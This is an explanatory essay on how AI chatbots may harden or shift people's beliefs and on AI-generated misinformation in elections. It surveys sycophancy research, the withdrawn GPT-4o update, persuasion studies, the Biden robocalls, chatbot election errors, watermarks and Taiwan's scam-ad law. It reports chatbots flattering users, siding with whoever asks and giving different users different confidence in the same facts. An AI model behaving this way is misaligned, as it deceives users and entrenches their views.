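Residents' letters become more alike if a chatbot gives them all the same few arguments about the flats, but supporters and opponents should move further apart if it agrees with whoever is using it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn about both effects, which at first seem contradictory. They call the second one belief reinforcement.

Both can come true because people can use the same wording and still reach different conclusions. Suppose two neighbours consult the same chatbot about the flats. One starts at 40 and the other at 60 on a scale from 0 (reject the plan) to 100 (approve it). The chatbot tells each that their concern is reasonable, adds arguments for the side they already favour, and drafts a letter about "balancing housing need with road safety". Afterwards, the first neighbour is at 20 and the second is at 80. The two letters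 share most of their phrasing and the neighbours' average view is still 50, but the gap between their views has grown from 20 points to 60.

In their February draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a model that is moderate on average but adapts to each user. They think it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger, since that depends on how far assistants are personalised, how firmly people hold their views and what developers find profitable.

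A belief can harden by becoming more extreme, more certain, or more resistant to new evidence. These changes can happen separately. For example, someone can become very sure of a moderate view. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry most about resistance to new evidence, but most experiments measure only extremity and certainty.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that post-training rewards answers people rate highly, and people often like hearing they are right. A developer can check a model's arithmetic against known correct answers, but has none for questions such as whether to oppose a new block of flats.

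The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it four days later. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

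The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI later withdrew had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. That gives users more control, though some may choose the personality that agrees with them most.

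Ratings are probably not the whole cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After the models had learned from example conversations, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

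The models were small, and none was a commercial chatbot learning from its users' clicks, so the result does not rule out that the thumbs-up reward contributed in OpenAI's case. But it suggests that much of the problem would remain if developers dropped such rewards. They would also have to change the example conversations, which they choose themselves.

### What memory adds

An assistant with memory saves notes about its user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. If it has noted that a resident dislikes the flats, it may frame an answer about the school budget to suit her as well.

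Telling an assistant which political group a user belongs to may be enough to shift its answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 450 American policy dilemmas, each with evidence for both sides. They then added a description of the user's political group, a statement of the user's opinion, or both, and measured how far the answers moved to the left or right. Some models responded more to the group and others to the opinion. Adding both generally moved the answers by less than the sum of the separate effects.

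OpenAI found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that memory alone would not create a problem for society. People would also have to use assistants in place of sources that used to expose them to disagreement, and developers would have to gain more from keeping users than from correcting them.

### How agreeable current chatbots are

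Whether personalised assistants harden beliefs depends heavily on the topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic grader, itself a Claude model, rated Claude as sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for relationships, 38% for spirituality, and 18% when users pushed back. Politics was not one of the categories.

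Tests on political questions find much more sycophancy. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared 13 models and found a median sycophancy rate of 50.0% when users asked for an opinion and 78.9% when they argued for one side. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 5.3% and 7.9%, so high rates are not inevitable.

*AI Pandering* (2026) describes conversations in which ChatGPT and Grok talked with AI-simulated users who had political leanings but never stated their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts to different users. Real users may be less consistent than simulated ones, which would give a chatbot less to adapt to.

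Friends flatter people too, but 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Developers can reduce sycophancy. One test began with real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in that test when giving relationship advice. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was also much less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet, but slightly more likely to discourage or moralise.

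### Does knowing the user make a chatbot more persuasive?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that a chatbot could use what it knows about a person to find the arguments most likely to persuade them. Their main evidence is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which 900 people debated online against either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal data about the participant, such as age and education.

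When GPT-4 with personal data and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. That gives odds of 64.4 to 35.6, or about 1.81 to 1, which is 81% higher than even odds of 1 to 1. An 81% increase in odds is a much smaller effect than 81% of people changing their minds, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%.

The figure is an advantage over human opponents, although both drafts by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues present it as an advantage over GPT-4 without personal data. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, found that GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds of agreement by 21.3% over a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Personal data may well have helped, but the study was too small to establish how much.

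A much larger study found that personalisation adds very little to a model's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A model simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Telling the model to provide plenty of information added 2.3 points, and extra training for persuasion could add more. These methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

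*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise describes the research as mixed, with some tailored messages beating generic ones and other large studies finding little benefit. But the chatbots in these experiments were trying to change people's minds. A sycophantic assistant has an easier task because it only needs to know which side the user is on.

### What agreeable chatbots do to opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested belief reinforcement directly in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views on gun control, and others to one instructed to question them. A third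 group discussed gun control with an ordinary version, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

In experiments, agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased. One experiment that separated flattery from information found that flattery made the conversation more enjoyable, but one-sided facts were mainly responsible for changing attitudes.

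One-sided facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose the neighbour who opposes the flats is 60% sure that such developments make roads more dangerous. If she is right, accidents rose after 70% of similar developments elsewhere, and if she is wrong, after 40%. The chatbot gives her five examples, all from places where accidents rose. If she takes them for a fair sample, each one multiplies her odds by 70/40, and her confidence rises to 96%. But the chatbot could have found five such places whether or not she was right. If she is wrong, a fair sample of five would typically contain two places where accidents rose and three where they didn't, and her confidence would fall to about 36%.

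In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had people use a chatbot while trying to discover the rule behind a sequence of numbers. People who used an ordinary chatbot became more certain without finding the rule, much as people did when the chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses.

The strongest evidence against belief reinforcement comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants stated their initial leaning, then decided with or without a chatbot's advice. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together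 by 0.22 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would drive those choices further apart.

This is probably because even a flattering adviser mentions things people have not considered. A more sycophantic version did this less, and its users' choices were about as far apart as those of people who had no advice.

| Chatbot | Attitudes on divisive political issues | Choices in 30 decisions |
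|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No effect | Closer together |
| Instructed to agree more | More extreme | No clear effect |
| Instructed to disagree | Less extreme | Not tested |

The table's "no effect" entry is Conlon and Schwardmann's reading of the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. On this evidence, current chatbots do not make opinions more extreme in a single conversation, but a developer could build one that does.

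People who used the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment became more confident in their choices, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. The two neighbours might therefore move closer together, from 40 and 60 to 45 and 55, while each becomes surer. On questions with a correct answer, people's accuracy also improved, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

### Chatbots that change minds

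AI can also weaken beliefs that people hold strongly. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

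Follow-up experiments suggest that the facts caused most of the effect. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it, depending on its instructions.

Other trials tested whether AI can reduce hostility between parties. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical Republican, while a control group debated whether cats or dogs are better. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a similar benefit from chatbots whose views did not match what people expected of their party. Argyle and colleagues' assistant, which helped people phrase their messages, also made opponents more tolerant.

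In these trials the researchers chose what the chatbot would do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues agree that AI could reduce polarisation but doubt that companies will design it to, because users reward agreement. The evidence on what users want is mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them. But in a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, people found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Perhaps people dislike being contradicted but also tire of flattery, in which case companies have little reason to make chatbots much more or much less agreeable than they are. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no clear trend towards more sycophancy across 54 other models.

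### The filter-bubble precedent

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser warned that search engines and social networks would enclose people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable content. The measured effects were smaller than many feared. That same year, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the share of conservatives among the people whom American conservatives and liberals encountered in different settings. The share was higher for conservatives by 7.5 percentage points on news websites, 16.8 among colleagues and 24.3 within families. In a study published in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the amount of content that more than 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. The users' political attitudes did not measurably change.

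Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that people overstated the danger of filter bubbles, but argue that chatbots differ because they hold conversations, adapt to individuals and remember them. The evidence for these differences is uneven. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, but that adapting to individuals added very little. Few studies have tested whether months of memory make a difference.

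### Telling lasting change from a brief effect

Most of these experiments consist of one short conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The total effect of repeated conversations depends on how quickly each shift fades. Suppose each conversation shifts a person's view by one point, and 40% of any shift survives each month. The total would level off at about 1.7 points with monthly conversations and about five with weekly ones. If nothing faded, weekly conversations would add up to 52 points in a year.

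A better test would follow people for several months as they use their own assistants, with researchers switching memory on for a random half. At the end, everyone could read the same new evidence, such as an independent traffic study of the flats. If the people with memory on changed their views less than the others, that would be the kind of hardening that most concerns Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

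Keeping participants would be difficult. In a study of political argument with AI, described in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 people completed the first session and only 350 completed the second. If people who dislike disagreement drop out, those who remain will look more open-minded than the original group. Researchers should also record what people do, such as whether a resident who becomes surer about the flats goes to the council meeting. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) warns that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always match.

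Whether an assistant hardens beliefs also depends on what it replaces. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people became less satisfied with their real-world relationships after weeks of using an agreeable chatbot. Someone who turns to a chatbot instead of arguing about politics with colleagues may hear less disagreement. But even a flattering chatbot may expose someone to more disagreement than the partisan channel that used to supply all his news.

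## Content produced faster than it can be checked

Contrary evidence should change a resident's mind about the flats only if it is sound, so somebody has to check it. General-purpose AI makes plausible articles, recordings and pictures very easy to produce, but checking them carefully still takes people time. This imbalance causes the epistemic flood, one of the seven failure modes that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list.

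Suppose a newsroom has five fact-checkers who each work eight hours a day and need an hour per claim, so together they can check 40 claims a day. If they receive 50, they miss ten. If they receive 500, they miss 460. They also have to choose which claims to check, and if this takes a minute per claim, it uses up some of their 40 hours:

| Claims received | Hours spent choosing | Claims checked | Share checked |
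|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 39 | 78% |
| 500 | 8.3 | 31 | 6% |

At 2,400 claims a day, choosing would take all 40 hours and nobody would check anything.

The extra claims take up the newsroom's checking time even if they are all true. It takes a minute to dismiss a post about the mayor's new car or a joke. The newsroom can discard yesterday's claims, while a public office still has to answer its backlog of letters, but a false claim about a vote does its harm on the day of the vote.

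AI also makes checking easier. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Chatbots probably help less with a claim that is an hour old, because a web search will not yet find any reporting on it.

### Ranking and correction

When there is too much to review by hand, platforms use software to rank posts by signals such as how fast they spread, how many accounts repeat them and how long people watch. Anyone with enough fake accounts can imitate these signals. A newsroom that checks the fastest-spreading claims first is vulnerable in the same way, because a campaign could fill its day with trivial claims that spread quickly. Ranking can also distort what people see without any manipulation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a large experiment on Twitter in which personalised ranking amplified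 political content, with some parts of the political spectrum amplified more than others.

Once fact-checkers have chosen a claim, they still have four things to do:

1. Find the variants, such as cropped copies, translations and reworded posts.
2. Trace the source, which may show who is responsible and whether more is coming.
3. Publish a correction that explains what is wrong.
4. Get the correction to the people who saw the claim.

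Losses at these steps multiply. If fact-checkers find 80% of the copies of a fake picture, and half of the people who saw those copies see the correction, the correction reaches 40% of the original audience.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

The fake Biden calls of January 2024 show how long each step can take. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs them from emails and subpoenas. At 8:57 on a Saturday morning, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to a street magician who knew how to use voice-cloning software. The magician sent him two recordings at 10:13, for a fee of $150. On Sunday evening, a calling company placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters. The widely repeated figure of 25,000 is close to the number Kramer asked for. Government Technology reported that officials' estimates ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 people.

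People discovered the deception almost at once. Kramer had made the calls appear to come from a local Democrat who was running a campaign for Biden, and the first puzzled voter called the number back at about 6:17 that evening. The Democrat spent that night and the next day correcting the message. On Monday the White House confirmed that the recording was fake.

Tracing the source took much longer. Investigators had to go through the telephone company Lingo Telecom and two calling firms to reach Kramer. One of the firms answered the FCC's subpoena on 7 February, 15 days after the primary, so officials could not have used its records to send a correction to the same people before they voted. The magician named Kramer publicly on 23 February.

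The penalties took longer still. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, which was $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, doubled because of the seriousness of the case. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges. The defence had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll and that the message never mentioned Biden's name (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). That November a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned such calls nationwide. Kramer refused to pay the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025).

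The FCC did not have to prove that the calls kept anyone from voting, because the law requires only an intent to deceive or harm. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate. AI supplied the voice, but Kramer also needed a list of voters, a calling company and a false caller ID, none of which depended on AI.

### Chatbot errors in the elections of 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent research measures how often chatbots give voters wrong answers when no one is trying to deceive them. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About one in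 three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. When asked about a district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them.

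Other tests also found high error rates. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes three from Europe, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes one from the United States.

| Election | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2025 | Four chatbots gave voting advice | The same two parties dominated 56% of interactions |
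| Hungary, 2026 | ChatGPT advised fictional voters | It failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90% of tests with a detailed profile based on Tisza's positions |
| Scotland, 2026 | Five AI services answered 75 questions | 34.1% of answers contained factual errors |
| US midterms, 2026 | Four chatbots answered questions about elections | Nearly 36% of answers contained a factual error |

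These percentages are not comparable, because the testers asked different questions and counted errors differently. This also makes it hard to measure progress since early 2024, when testers rated more than half of the answers from five older models inaccurate, according to the Associated Press' *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024).

The tests also do not show how many people acted on a wrong answer. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections in May. The researchers in Hungary did not claim that chatbots had affected the result. But these errors are unusually hard to correct, because an election office cannot see which deadline a chatbot gave a particular voter.

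### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that they had been right. Their main argument is that a falsehood has no effect unless people see it, and people already had no attention to spare. The internet had plenty of misinformation before AI, and most of it went unnoticed. Only a small minority of people consume a lot of it, and they look for it, so producing more does not greatly increase how much people read.

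They add that better fakes are often unnecessary. Someone who wants to believe a story will accept an old photograph with a false caption. Persuasion is also difficult: 40 field experiments on American campaign contact and advertising found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. (Conversations with chatbots have moved opinions more than this in experiments, though mostly on policy issues.)

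Evidence from 2024 broadly supports the sceptics. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results, according to Tech Policy Press's *The AI Election Panic*. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that the feared catastrophe did not happen but warn against mistaking this for stability. In 2026, CyberScoop reported that American campaigns were using deepfakes of their opponents.

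The argument also weakens the newsroom example. If 450 of the 500 claims reach almost nobody, the fact-checkers can safely ignore them. They only need to check the claims that attract attention, and the number of those probably grows much more slowly than the number people can produce.

The sceptics' case is weaker where people do not choose their sources. Voters in New Hampshire, for example, received a fake call from Biden without seeking it out. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could matter more on subjects about which little else is available. Chatbots make this exception more important because they may answer from the only page they find. In a BBC test, a journalist spent about 20 minutes on a blog post that declared him the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating parts of it, though Claude was not. Chatbots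 could repeat false claims about a candidate for county office in the same way, since almost as little may be written about her.

Simon and Altay are also reassured that most people rely on a few trusted outlets, which they describe as generally transparent about their use of AI. But American newspapers rarely disclosed the AI text that Russell and colleagues detected in their articles. Readers therefore have less reason to assume that a person has checked every article from a familiar outlet, though the lack of disclosure does not make the articles false.

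### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at an airport. The crowd was real, and thousands of people had seen it and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). A secretly recorded conversation between two people would have been much harder to prove genuine.

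Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about it, but generally not when people had seen a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing fake video was easy to make, so video may offer less protection now.

General distrust can grow even if nobody lies about a particular recording. If one in 100 videos of politicians is fake and a viewer cannot tell which, she can be 99% confident in any one of them. If 30 in 100 are fake, her confidence should fall to 70%, which makes every genuine video weaker evidence. In a 2020 experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British people versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who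 were uncertain trusted news on social media less.

Simon and Altay suggest that alarm about AI in elections could itself reduce trust in democracy. Surveys that show rising distrust are therefore hard to interpret, since people may be reacting to fakes they have seen or to news reports about fakes.

### Watermarks, provenance records and labels

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. In one method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 favoured words. A text with 140 is almost certainly watermarked, because fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts would reach that count by chance. But if someone rewrites half of the words, the expected count falls to 120. A platform that used 120 as its threshold would wrongly flag nearly 3,000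 of every million human texts.

Watermarks are still useful for finding careless or honest users of AI, but they do little against a determined deceiver, who can use an open-weight model and leave the watermark out.

Provenance records help verify genuine pictures. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of a picture's origin and edits, and later tampering invalidates the signature. This could reduce the liar's dividend, because a signed photograph of a crowd is harder to dismiss as fake. But many platforms remove these records when people upload pictures, and most genuine pictures have never had one, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake. A signed record also cannot show whether the crowd gathered for the reason the caption gives.

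Labelling an item "AI-generated" does not tell readers whether it is true. Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that this label made people in Britain and the United States less likely to believe headlines, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. A label that identifies a specific deception, such as "this is not the president's voice", would be more useful, but someone has to check the recording first.

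### Fast official replies

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Taiwan's government tried to answer rumours with jokes that people would want to share, a strategy it called "humor over rumor". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that agencies produced accurate replies within minutes of spotting a hoax. This preserves free speech because officials add information instead of removing posts. It works best when the agency knows the answer and the public trusts it. Neither condition is assured in an election, when the government is often a contestant. An agency that received 500 rumours a day would also have to choose which to answer, as the newsroom does.

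### Taiwan's law on scam advertisements

In early 2024, many of the advertisements on Facebook and YouTube in Taiwan used deepfakes of well-known people. One showed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, apparently selling cryptocurrency. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, says that the scammers paid more per click than small businesses did and that Facebook's ranking therefore favoured the scammers' ads.

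That March the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers asking what it should do. From the thousands who volunteered, it chose 447 people who resembled the population, and they discussed proposals online in groups of about ten. One proposal would have made platforms liable for victims' losses, and another would have slowed connections to platforms that did not comply. According to Tang, more than 85% of the participants were happy with the final package and the rest could accept it.

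A Taiwanese law against fraud took effect on 31 July 2024. Platforms must verify advertisers' identities and can be fined up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000) if they fail to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of official notice (Shan, 2024, *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*).

Tang, citing official sources, says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. The digital ministry's published figures show declines at least as large. Fake celebrity advertisements fell by over 96%, from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 about a year later, according to the Taipei Times (2025). By the end of June 2026, advertisements for high-risk investment scams were 99% below their 2024 peak, according to Taiwan News.

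A large fall in scam advertisements therefore seems likely, but these figures do not show how much of it the law caused. The Ministry of Digital Affairs also credits its AI detection tools, which arrived in the same period. Measuring from the worst week exaggerates any decline, and the figures leave out advertisements that the ministry fails to detect. The ministry reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, an average of about 88,000 a week. Scammers evidently kept trying, so the improvement may mostly be that fewer of their advertisements reached the public.

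In July 2025, police told the Taipei Times (2025) that investment scams with fake celebrity endorsements were still prevalent on social media. Tang's description of the problem as "all but solved" is more accurate for the advertisements than for the scams, which can move to private messages.

The law avoids much of the checking problem by putting the burden on companies that are paid to carry the advertisements. Regulators could do the same with paid political messages. Lingo's settlement over the Biden calls, for example, required it to check its customers more thoroughly. Unpaid posts are harder to regulate this way because there is no paying customer to identify. It is also much harder for officials to agree on what counts as a political falsehood than to recognise a fake Jensen Huang selling cryptocurrency.
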